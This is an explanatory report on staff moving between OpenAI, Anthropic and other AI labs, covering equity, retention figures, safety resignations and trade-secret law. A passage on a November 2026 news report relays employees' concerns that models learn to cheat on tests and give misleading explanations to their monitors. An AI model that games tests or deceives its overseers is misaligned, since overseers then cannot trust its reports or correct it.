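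A private company has to make up for this with the hope of a larger gain, and Axios thought that a listing could give OpenAI and Anthropic an advantage over rivals whose shares already traded. A listing would let employees sell their shares, which is a more dependable benefit than a rise in price. It does not in itself make a company more valuable, so employees gain from the price only if investors on the stock market pay more than the last private investors did, and those private investors already knew that a listing was coming. At $1 trillion, OpenAI's shares would be worth only about 17% more than at $852 billion, assuming it issued no new ones.

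People who joined late had missed most of the increase in Anthropic's valuation. One reported valuation in mid-2025 was $61.5 billion. An employee who received $4 million of shares at that price would have held about $65 million worth a year later, before allowing for dilution from new shares issued to investors. For someone who joined in July 2026 to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth about $16 trillion. Few of the new recruit's shares would have vested by the listing, and the price could fall before the rest did.

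Employees who change jobs forfeit their unvested shares but keep their vested ones. In 2024, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel vested shares. An OpenAI employee who moved to Anthropic in the summer of 2026 could therefore end up with shares in both companies, which is safer than depending on one.

The listings help explain why people left DeepMind or a start-up for OpenAI or Anthropic. Thinking Machines could also offer its staff shares, but Kahn and Goldman noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to give employees a large payout much sooner. The listings explain less about moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, because both companies were due to list. Anthropic was due to list sooner and its value had been rising faster, which may have tempted some people. The Decoder mentioned the listings in its headline about Chan, but his post, as reported, does not.

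### Recruits who come for the money

An unnamed source familiar with the matter told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about new people joining Anthropic for the money and not for its mission. The report is second-hand, but Amodei had good reason to worry. In 2025 he had kept to fixed pay levels when Meta tried to hire his staff.

That policy protected Anthropic against bidding wars, but it could not filter out recruits who mainly wanted money once the company's shares had become so attractive. An applicant didn't need to negotiate when the standard grant might multiply in value. It also became harder to judge why existing employees stayed, because belief in the mission and the wish to keep unvested shares both gave them a reason to turn down other offers. OpenAI, which also gave its staff very valuable shares, had the same difficulty.

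Some researchers believed their expertise would command high pay for only a few more years, Axios reported, because AI systems would eventually do more of the work of developing new models. This gave them another reason to secure shares soon, while the labs still needed to compete for people. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers, said even clients with a lot of stock often asked her what would happen if their luck changed.

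The same expectation can point to a less selfish motive. Axios wrote that many in the industry thought models would soon begin to improve on their own, and that researchers were deciding where they wanted to be when it happened. Karpathy's remark that the next few years would be "especially formative" sounds more like this motive than a concern with pay, although he did not say what he meant. Several of the year's recruits were also helping to bring the change about, which would reduce the labs' need for people like them if they succeeded. Karpathy was using Claude to speed up pre-training research, and Weng was reportedly going to do related work at OpenAI.

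In the summer of 2026 there was little sign that demand for the best-known researchers was falling. Labs were automating parts of their research and paying very large sums for the few people who knew how to direct it. Automation may well reduce the bargaining power of ordinary researchers first, and for a time make the most experienced ones more valuable. The belief that this will happen could influence where people choose to work whether or not it is correct, since they have to choose before they know.

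### Zeki's ratios and the effect of growth

In August 2026, Zeki gave Nolan exclusive data that included the ratio of arrivals to departures at each of four labs. SignalFire had used the same measure in August 2025.

| Lab | People hired for each one who left | Period | Average yearly growth in these staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
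| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not published |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

The figures cover research scientists, research and machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. They leave out managers, executives, interns, and non-technical or customer-facing staff. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and may have missed some employees. SignalFire's ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI were both between 2 and 3, much lower and closer together than Zeki's, perhaps partly because SignalFire covered a wider range of engineers.

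DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, while those for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025 and so cannot show the effect of Karpathy's move or of anything else that happened in 2026. Zeki compiled its data in August, when the third quarter was at most two-thirds over, so a few weeks of heavy departures could have lowered DeepMind's ratio considerably. Comparing it with DeepMind's ratio in the second quarter of 2023, which was about 12, is more informative.

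This kind of ratio also depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two firms each have 100 employees and lose 10 in a year. If the first grows by 100 people, it must hire 110, and its ratio is 11 to 1. If the second grows by 20, it must hire 30, and its ratio is 3 to 1. The first appears almost four times as good at keeping employees, even though they are equally likely to leave either firm.

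Dividing a firm's growth rate by one less than its ratio removes this effect and gives leavers as a share of the staff the firm started with. This share is 10% for both firms (100% divided by 10 for the first, and 20% divided by 2 for the second).

The same calculation gives about 7% for Anthropic (152% divided by 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (97% divided by 4.7), so growth does not explain most of the gap between them. If Anthropic had lost people at OpenAI's rate while growing as fast as it did, its ratio would have been about 8, well below 22. On these figures, Anthropic was better at keeping its researchers and engineers.

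The estimate is rough because it combines average growth rates since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone. If OpenAI had grown by only 50% in 2025, its departure rate would be about 11%, and the gap would be much narrower. Anthropic's rate may also look low because so many of its employees were new. People seldom leave in their first months, and those with large unvested grants have a particular reason to wait.

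SignalFire's June 2026 report put attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, slightly above the estimate for Anthropic and well below the one for OpenAI. It gave no comparable figure for the labs themselves. It also found that recruiters and other human resources employees made up 9.2% of the workforce across OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and three smaller companies, a larger share than at the big technology companies. SignalFire attributed this partly to the labs' aggressive recruitment from one another.

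## September to December 2026: resignations and a move to OpenAI

Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in about May 2026 and resigned four months later. On 8 September he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said he was leaving the industry. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

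Few people outside the two companies had heard of him. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a 27-year-old British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend had urged the mathematician to stop working on pre-training because it could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on. He said he had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to.

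He criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. In his thread, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it but were caught in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA “podría matarnos a todos* summarises the thread in Spanish. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

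He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what it would do later, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His praise of Anthropic deserves some weight because he had worked at both companies, but he had been at Anthropic only four months and did not work on safety. The day after he resigned, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company conceded that some of its earlier claims about what the models had believed were too strong.

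### Anthropic's response

Neither company commented immediately, but two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon while staying in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

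Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the interview, covered in Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he pointed out that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company, and said Coxon was criticising the industry, not Anthropic. Coxon did rank Anthropic first, but his resignation post accused both companies by name.

Amodei then defended the reasoning that Coxon had attacked, saying that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would be in charge of the technology. Coxon had called it an arrogant gamble for a private company to accept the race on those grounds. They agreed about the danger and the need for coordination, but disagreed about what a company should do until other companies agree to slow down.

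Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs from the early stages of training, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those countries' governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the plan. Coxon made a similar proposal with a narrower first step, in which OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to restrict AI that improves itself.

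### Safety reputation as a reason to join

Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic because it was known for its work on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Indulgexpress says this was part of the reason. Few people who made this move have said so as plainly. Coxon worked in pre-training, so his move is also evidence that the reputation attracts people who make models more capable, not just alignment researchers such as Jan Leike. However, he gave this reason after resigning over safety, and may by then have remembered it as more important than it was.

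He left Anthropic because he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AGI unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, though he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. Its reputation as the safer lab can help someone choose between it and OpenAI, but not decide whether to work at either. That reputation may also attract the people most likely to question working at any such lab, in which case some of them will leave over the same safety concerns that led them to join.

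Like John Schulman, Coxon arrived from OpenAI but did not stay. His change of employer would probably have gone unreported if he had not resigned so dramatically. Many other little-known researchers have presumably moved in either direction without any coverage, so lists of moves drawn from press reports are probably incomplete.

He gave up his unvested shares by leaving Anthropic two months early. Employees there had to stay six months before any shares vested, he told Axios. OpenAI had abolished its own waiting period the previous December. Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. But Daniel Kokotajlo had arguably risked more in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and could have lost equity he had already earned.

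Some supporters of faster AI development saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided on his own to leave and had then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, some of whom helped to spread his message. He forfeited his Anthropic shares, which counts against the theory, but he kept his OpenAI shares, which could gain from rules that protected the leading companies. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a professor at Stanford asked him in November why he had not given them up, he replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". His stake gives him a reason to want OpenAI to do well, which makes his harsher criticism of the company more credible.

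### Leave the labs, or work inside them?

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) in Digital Market Reports. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* mentions a former OpenAI safety employee, apparently Robinson, who wanted Silicon Valley to bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers design systems so that no single fault or human mistake can cause a disaster.

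On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published an essay urging people like Robinson to leave. The essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite choice a year earlier. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he wrote long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. The essay also discusses whether people focused on safety should work at frontier labs. He had shown it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing, but said he was speaking only for himself.

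One argument for a job like his is that Anthropic will train Claude whether or not he works there, and a person who has studied the dangers for years may make better decisions about how the model should behave than whoever would otherwise get the job. Alignment researchers also need access to the newest models, which outsiders often lack. Dylan Scandinaro could have given much the same reasons for leaving Anthropic to run preparedness at OpenAI.

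This argument is much weaker for pre-training, because a pre-training researcher who succeeds makes the next model more powerful, while Carlsmith may make Claude safer if he does his job well. Coxon seems to have accepted the distinction. He said at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", which would have meant changing jobs within Anthropic. He also said he might go back to a lab.

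One objection to Bengio's advice is that the most worried employees would be the first to follow it, leaving decisions to colleagues who worry less. Bengio's supporters could reply that the worried employees have little power and that their presence makes a lab look more responsible than it is. Karpathy had doubted in March that employees would have much influence once the stakes became really high.

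Coxon gave some evidence that employees do have influence when he complained in November that the labs only talked about slowing down to appease them and prevent a "mass exodus". If he is right, executives take the risk of many people leaving at once into account. An employee who leaves alone gives up that bargaining power and achieves little, unless the resignation attracts as much attention as Coxon's did. A group that stays and threatens to leave together might achieve more. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

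Safety researchers can also work outside the labs. Joe Benton, who had competed with Coxon on Britain's International Mathematical Olympiad team, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, the evaluation organisation that Tom Cunningham had joined after OpenAI. Benton wrote afterwards that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this". Evaluators are free to criticise the labs but depend on them for access. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies would ease that problem if the companies carried it out.

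### Cat Wu goes to OpenAI

Catherine "Cat" Wu is the best-known person to have gone directly from Anthropic to OpenAI. She was head of product for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of its public faces. She left on Friday 30 October and announced her exit the following Tuesday without mentioning a reason or a new job. A day later she said she was joining OpenAI.

Wu had worked as an engineer at technology start-ups and then as an investor at Index Ventures before she joined Anthropic in the summer of 2024 as a product manager for its research teams. At the time, Claude Code was a small internal tool. In her farewell message, she recalled asking it to build a reinforcement learning environment. She guided it for dozens of hours without writing any code by hand, Infobae reports, and the experience persuaded her to join the project.

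Boris Cherny built the first version of Claude Code, and Wu helped turn it into a commercial product. By February 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year, according to IT之家's *前 Anthropic Claude Code 产品负责人 Cat Wu 跳槽加入 OpenAI，负责核心产品管理*. Wu also led the product side of Cowork, a similar tool for office work.

She had left Anthropic once before, in 2025, when she and Cherny went to Cursor, a start-up that makes a competing programming tool. They returned about two weeks later. Such a short absence would barely affect Anthropic's retention figures, but for those two weeks the company had lost the two people most closely identified with one of its most successful products.

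At OpenAI she heads product management for the core products and reports to Thibault Sottiaux. Mint adds that she will work with the heads of business and consumer products, Nick Turley and Ashley Alexander. Her job therefore covers more than Codex, although her experience is relevant to Codex, which is OpenAI's rival to Claude Code.

Wu said she respected OpenAI for showing that scaling up models works, reaching more than a billion people and treating good products as part of its mission. She wanted to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that leave users in control. These reasons, none of which is a complaint about Anthropic, are natural for someone in her profession, since OpenAI could offer her a far larger consumer audience.

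She was the third prominent member of the Claude Code team to leave within about ten days. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, had his last day on 23 October. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who had spent more than a year on the project, announced on 24 October that he was leaving and said he wanted a rest before starting something new. He recommended that people follow Wu for news of the product, so he may not have known that she was about to leave. Neither man announced a move to OpenAI. None of the three is known to have described trouble in the team, though their leaving so close together may be a sign of it.

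Benzinga's claim that no comparable Anthropic researcher had gone to OpenAI still holds after Wu's move if "researcher" is taken literally. She managed products, and her work with Anthropic's research teams does not make her a scientist. SignalFire's figures for engineers and Zeki's for technical staff would probably both exclude her. The literal definition of "researcher" would also exclude Clive Chan, who designed chips at OpenAI.

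Her move counts more against the broader impression that prominent people go only to Anthropic. She was better known than Scandinaro and had helped build one of Anthropic's biggest sources of revenue. Benzinga's claim was about researchers and dates from May, so her move does not refute it. But anyone who repeated it in December as a description of where talent in general was going would be wrong.

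### The stock market listing

Wu left 20 days before Anthropic went public, and some people asked whether money had influenced the timing. Dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026) found it strange that she would leave just as colleagues expected to sell a large part of their shares. Others suspected that leaving would let her sell sooner than employees who stayed. She replied on X that she did not know how her exit affected when she could sell, and that this had played no part in her decision.

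Vesting rules largely explain the first puzzle. Employees who leave normally keep their vested shares, so Wu did not have to be at Anthropic on the day of the listing to profit from it. She had been there for more than two years, so on an ordinary four-year schedule roughly half her original grant would have vested. She would have lost the other half whether she left in October or the day after the listing.

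The second suspicion depends on the lock-up. In a typical listing, shareholders agree not to sell for up to 180 days. The agreement usually covers former employees who still own shares, so leaving would not let them sell early. But when a lock-up ends, companies often bar current staff from trading in the weeks before financial results, and former staff can escape that rule. Companies can also release groups of shareholders at different times. Leaving can therefore sometimes allow an earlier sale. Mint does not say which terms prompted the speculation about Wu, and her denial is the only direct evidence.

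Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It had been valued at nearly $1 trillion in July. A recruit who received $4 million in shares in July would have held about $7 million on paper, ignoring dilution. Under the six-month rule that Coxon described, none of those shares would vest until January. If Coxon had stayed, his first shares would have vested about two weeks before the listing.

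A 180-day lock-up starting on the day of the listing would end in mid-May 2027. Employees who stay mainly for the money would have a reason to wait at least until then, so departures before that date are weak evidence of how many will remain once they can sell. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was already asking job candidates a blunt question about money.

### Doubts inside both companies

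On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat on tests instead of doing the task properly. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

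The two problems reinforce each other because developers who catch a model cheating can change its training, but they may not catch it if it gives a false explanation of what it did. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that one researcher said of future models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

Some employees thought their companies could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back a release even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

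Some employees feared that executives would put profit first, and Anthropic's executives now answered to public shareholders. In early trading on the day of the report, the shares fell below the $83 offer price for the first time, but by 4 December they were well above it again.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the two workforces, so the report can't establish how common these doubts were. But it fits what Hubinger and Marks had said under their own names in September. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to change in June, as models became more capable and more persistent.

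In 2024, an OpenAI employee who shared these fears could reasonably hope, as Leike apparently did, that Anthropic would handle the danger better. By November 2026 this was harder to believe, because Anthropic employees were describing the same problems with their own models. Someone might still prefer Anthropic for its greater candour or its alignment research. But anyone who thinks that nobody should yet be training stronger models has little reason to move from one company to the other.

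## What a researcher takes to a rival, and what the law allows

Max Schwarzer left OpenAI for Anthropic in March 2026, shortly after his team delivered GPT-5.3-Codex. He had to leave OpenAI's code, data and documents behind, but he kept what he had learned by working on them. Much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and can't easily write down.

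Judgement about which experiments to run is probably the most valuable thing a researcher takes to a rival. Researchers have many more ideas than computing power to test them, so they try most ideas on small models first, and some that work there don't improve large ones. Someone who has watched dozens of ideas succeed or fail at full scale can better guess which to try next. Axios lists this judgement among the things the most coveted researchers offer beyond what is in papers and code.

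Knowledge of what failed is especially hard to get without hiring the researchers who have it, because labs have little reason to publish their failures. Labs may also be publishing less overall. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules. When a lab publishes less, its rivals have more reason to hire its researchers.

Few people have experience of very large training runs, because few companies can pay for them. A run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Chips fail, and the model's error sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Somebody then has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved version or stop, and every day is expensive. A written guide would help, but someone who has made these decisions before will probably make them faster and waste less.

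Researchers can also help a rival recruit their former colleagues. They know who solved the hard problems inside their old lab, which outsiders often can't tell, and they may already have those people's trust. Schwarzer said many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic before him.

Researchers also leave behind advantages that nobody forbids them to take. Axios points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. A new arrival has to learn unfamiliar software and persuade colleagues who have never worked with them.

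### A dead end worth $40 million

Suppose a researcher at Lab A spends a year on a new training method. The method helps small models, so the lab tries it on larger and larger ones, spends $40 million (an invented figure), and finds the benefit disappears. The lab publishes nothing. The researcher then moves to Lab B, where a team is about to start the same experiments. When the team asks for her opinion, she says she would spend the money on something else, without mentioning Lab A or handing over any files. Lab B takes her advice and saves most of the $40 million and perhaps a year of work.

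Lawyers call secret knowledge of what doesn't work a negative trade secret. Waymo, Google's self-driving spin-off, claimed one when it accused Uber of stealing its technology by hiring its lead engineer. According to Courthouse News' *Worker Mobility & Trade Secrets Still at Odds After Waymo-Uber War*, it was one of eight secrets in dispute, and Waymo said it had spent $50 million finding out what didn't work. Uber settled for $245 million in stock during the 2018 trial, before a verdict. James Pooley, a trade-secret expert, told Courthouse News that more than 90% of research and development money goes toward learning what doesn't work. If that is even roughly true of AI, a large part of what a lab knows and its rivals don't is which approaches fail.

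Whether the researcher broke the law depends on how much she revealed. Under California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't generally know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can exist only in someone's memory, so she may have broken the law even if she took no files. *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes*, in Business Law Today, cites a drafters' comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's law, that proof that a process will not work "could be of great value to a competitor".

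Employees may use their general skill and experience in a new job, even if they acquired it in the old one. Saying "I doubt this will scale" is close to using general skill. Telling the new lab at what size the method fails, which settings the old lab tried and what caused the problem is much closer to disclosing a secret.

Courts have given little guidance on cases between these extremes. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer who represented Uber, wrote in 2018 that only one California appeals court had addressed negative trade secrets. In 1990 it protected a list of businesses that had turned down a company's services, but only because the list gave away the company's actual customers. A federal court in California called software engineers' know-how about what does and doesn't work "too nebulous" to protect. Pritt would protect knowledge of failures only where it reveals something that works. Farella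 Braun + Martel's *Protecting "What Not to Do" as a Negative Trade Secret* says California law generally protects such knowledge, but acknowledges that courts have found it hard to identify.

Even if the researcher did break the law, Lab A would probably never find out, because an experiment that Lab B decides not to run leaves no trace in its products. Pritt imagines an engineer who shakes his head when his new team proposes an approach he knows is a dead end. Courthouse News reports that companies don't sue over negative information alone because, without missing files, its use would be too hard to prove or even detect. A judge can order someone to return a laptop, but it is hard to see what a court could do about a result she remembers.

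Arturo Gonzalez, another of Uber's lawyers, argued that silence can be dangerous. He imagined an engineer who knows from her old job that moving a surgical device to the left will hit a patient's nerve, and whose new boss tells her to move it left. The same argument would apply to an AI researcher who knows that a training method led a model to deceive the people monitoring it. The argument is much weaker when the dead end only wastes money. Pooley has a reasonable reply in that case, that companies will spend less on research if an employee can take the results to a competitor.

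### Non-compete clauses in California and at DeepMind

A non-compete clause stops people from joining a rival, so their former employer doesn't have to police what they say there. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has rejected such clauses since 1872. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids them in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions. The legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023) made void clauses unenforceable wherever people signed them and let workers sue an employer that uses one and recover legal fees if they win. Jan Leike could therefore announce his job at Anthropic less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, and Cat Wu could announce hers at OpenAI within days of leaving Anthropic.

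London-based DeepMind reportedly makes some departing staff wait before joining a rival. Former employees described non-compete clauses of six months for individual contributors on projects such as Gemini and a year for senior researchers, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spend that time on garden leave, on full pay but barred from working elsewhere. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards.

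English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains that a duty of confidentiality may not be enough, because sensitive knowledge can be hard to separate from an employee's accumulated experience. The researcher in the example has this problem. A year's wait would keep her out of Lab B's planning meetings until some of her knowledge was out of date. But it would also keep out people who had no secrets worth protecting, and they would lose some of their skill during a year away from frontier research.

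The British government plans to restrict these clauses. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the reform will cover the whole economy, but that ministers have not yet chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold. They have promised to publish a detailed position in early 2027. In the meantime, a DeepMind researcher who took a job in California could try to rely on California's law, though an English court need not follow it.

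### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Where companies can't use non-competes, they can still sue over trade secrets. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that new federal trade secret cases rose about 20% in 2025, to a record 1,552.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company has to show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret. In some states it can instead argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. California's courts reject this argument because it would amount to a non-compete, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains. If they accepted it, OpenAI could have argued that Schwarzer would inevitably use what he knew of its post-training, even if he took nothing.

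Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 after eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but let xAI try again, mainly because xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI and not what OpenAI itself had done.

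A court order that xAI won early on had weakened its case. The order barred Li from any job at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The order may have protected xAI's secrets, but because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that the company had used his knowledge through his work there.

xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to learn what Li knew about them, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Lin found that merely receiving what a candidate volunteers is not enough for misappropriation. She also considered questions about previous work a routine part of hiring. If she ruled otherwise, she wrote,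 employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work".

She dismissed the case for good on 15 June (Reuters, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). xAI has also sued Li, who denies wrongdoing (The Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*).

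If the ruling survives the appeal, labs will be largely free to ask job candidates from a rival about their experience. The candidates have less protection, because someone who reveals a secret in an interview can be liable even if the company interviewing them is not.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July. It alleges that Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer, kept a company laptop and, while working for OpenAI, exploited a login bug to download dozens of confidential files. It also alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple executive, used Apple's secret project names in job interviews and asked candidates to bring "actual parts". OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

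Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple interview guides, scripts and technical presentations, but refused Apple early access to OpenAI's hardware research (Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026)). At a hearing on 14 October, he said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI avoided one by agreeing not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. The judge can enforce that promise. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, OpenAI must also collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices.

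On 27 November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets and pressuring its suppliers (Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI had alleged in October that an employee who returned to Apple after six months had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's information through the employee. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027 and that neither company has yet proved its allegations.

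OpenAI is also challenging terms that bar former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. This is consistent with its own practice, since it told its former employees in 2024 that it would not enforce its non-solicitation terms. Apple's position has changed more. In 2020 it won a case against a company called Hooked Media, in which a California court ruled that employees may use their own knowledge in a new job. The court wrote that stopping them would be "equivalent to retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete".

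Apple's evidence concerns a laptop, files and physical parts, all of which can leave traces. A stolen training method would be harder for an outsider to detect. Beck Reed Riden says this is partly because developers do not fully understand how their own models work. But a copied method should appear in a lab's code and experiment records, whether or not anyone can explain the finished model. The greater obstacle is getting those records, because a company has to present a plausible case before a court will let it search them.

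Indirect evidence is sometimes enough. In 2019 a court sided with the self-driving company WeRide after an expert said that the ten weeks since WeRide's former employee had left were too short for a rival to have developed the abilities it showed. This inference would be much harder to draw about a frontier lab, because all frontier labs improve their models so quickly.

### What studies of other industries suggest

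Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while engineers in California could move freely between firms, which spread their know-how. The argument is plausible, but the two regions also differed in culture and industry, so Gilson could not isolate the effect of the law.

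Michigan provided a better test when it lifted its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to track inventors' job changes before and after the ban ended, both in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was larger for people with narrow specialities or skills tied to one firm.

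Pre-training researchers resemble these narrow specialists, since only a handful of companies do their kind of work at full scale. Non-competes might therefore reduce movement between OpenAI and Anthropic by more than 8%. But that figure comes from 1980s Michigan, a center of the car industry, where few employers could have offered an inventor millions of dollars to move.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, examines how star analysts performed after changing employers. It covers 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996, who counted as stars if investors voted them into an annual magazine ranking. Overall, those who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was worst for those who moved alone or to a bank with weaker resources. Analysts who moved between equally capable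 banks did worse for about two years, while those who took colleagues along or joined a stronger bank showed no significant drop.

Researchers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic join a company with comparable resources, and many already have former colleagues there. On this evidence, any loss of performance should be small or temporary. If researchers do need time to settle in, Anthropic may not have gotten the best from John Schulman, who stayed six months, or Jacob Coxon, who stayed four.

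The comparison with analysts is loose, however. Investors could judge an analyst's published reports, but large teams build new AI models, and outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. The recent figures on AI staff from SignalFire and Zeki do not show individual contributions either, because they track only where people work.

### What Karpathy could still know

Karpathy joined Anthropic 27 months after leaving OpenAI, so a one-year non-compete would have expired long before. Since he left, OpenAI has released its reasoning models and the GPT-5 series, and it has probably replaced many of the methods he knew for midtraining and synthetic data. Trade secrets have no fixed expiry date, so he must still keep confidential any that remain secret and valuable, but most of what he remembered was probably worth much less by 2026.

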